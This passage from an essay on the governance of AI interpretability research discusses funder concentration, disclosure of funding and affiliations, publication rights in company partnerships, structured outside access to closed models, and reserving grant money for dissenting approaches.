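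Having several funders helps only if a researcher rejected by one has a realistic chance with another. Cunningham's team drew on several funding sources for its SAE work, whereas MATS depends almost entirely on two linked funders.

Better disclosure is the easiest improvement to make. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the norms for disclosing industry funding in technology research lenient, and Gnewuch and colleagues warn that authors sometimes leave funders out of their acknowledgements. Affiliations can also mislead. Those on the *circuit-tracer* paper, for example, would suggest that Michael Hanna had no tie to Anthropic. Interpretability papers could routinely state who proposed the project, who supervised it and who supplied the computing power. Readers could then study influence on research agendas directly instead of guessing at it from employers and grants.

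The right to publish matters most when findings could damage a company. Strauss and colleagues say that academic partnerships with AI companies typically restrict access and require the company's approval before publication. A contract could instead give the company a fixed period to check for security problems, without the power to block the paper. Funders' promises already differ, with OpenAI's Superalignment team having promised more openness than the Alignment Project does. None of this is evidence that a funder has blocked an interpretability paper, but such promises are tested only when a researcher finds something embarrassing.

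A right to publish is also of little use to people who can't run the experiment. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access to data on how people use AI systems. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. A similar arrangement for interpretability could let outsiders run approved experiments on a closed model's activations without receiving a copy of the model. The publicly funded NDIF already lets researchers run such experiments remotely on open models, so much of the technology exists. Companies would still have to protect their models from theft, and outsiders would need assurance that a company couldn't reject an experiment because it feared the result.

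No funder seems to have reserved money for interpretability research that challenges the prevailing approach, though some have come close. MATS accepted some lower-scoring mentors to add variety, Schmidt Sciences invited negative results, and Open Philanthropy asked for alternatives to SAEs.

A funder could set aside, say, 10% of its budget for proposals that reviewers considered rigorous but disagreed about strongly. The funder then wouldn't have to decide which approaches counted as dissenting, a label that applicants would quickly learn to claim if it helped them get funded. For a budget the size of Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, 10% would be $4 million, enough for 57 grants the size of the one that supported Nanda's independent research.
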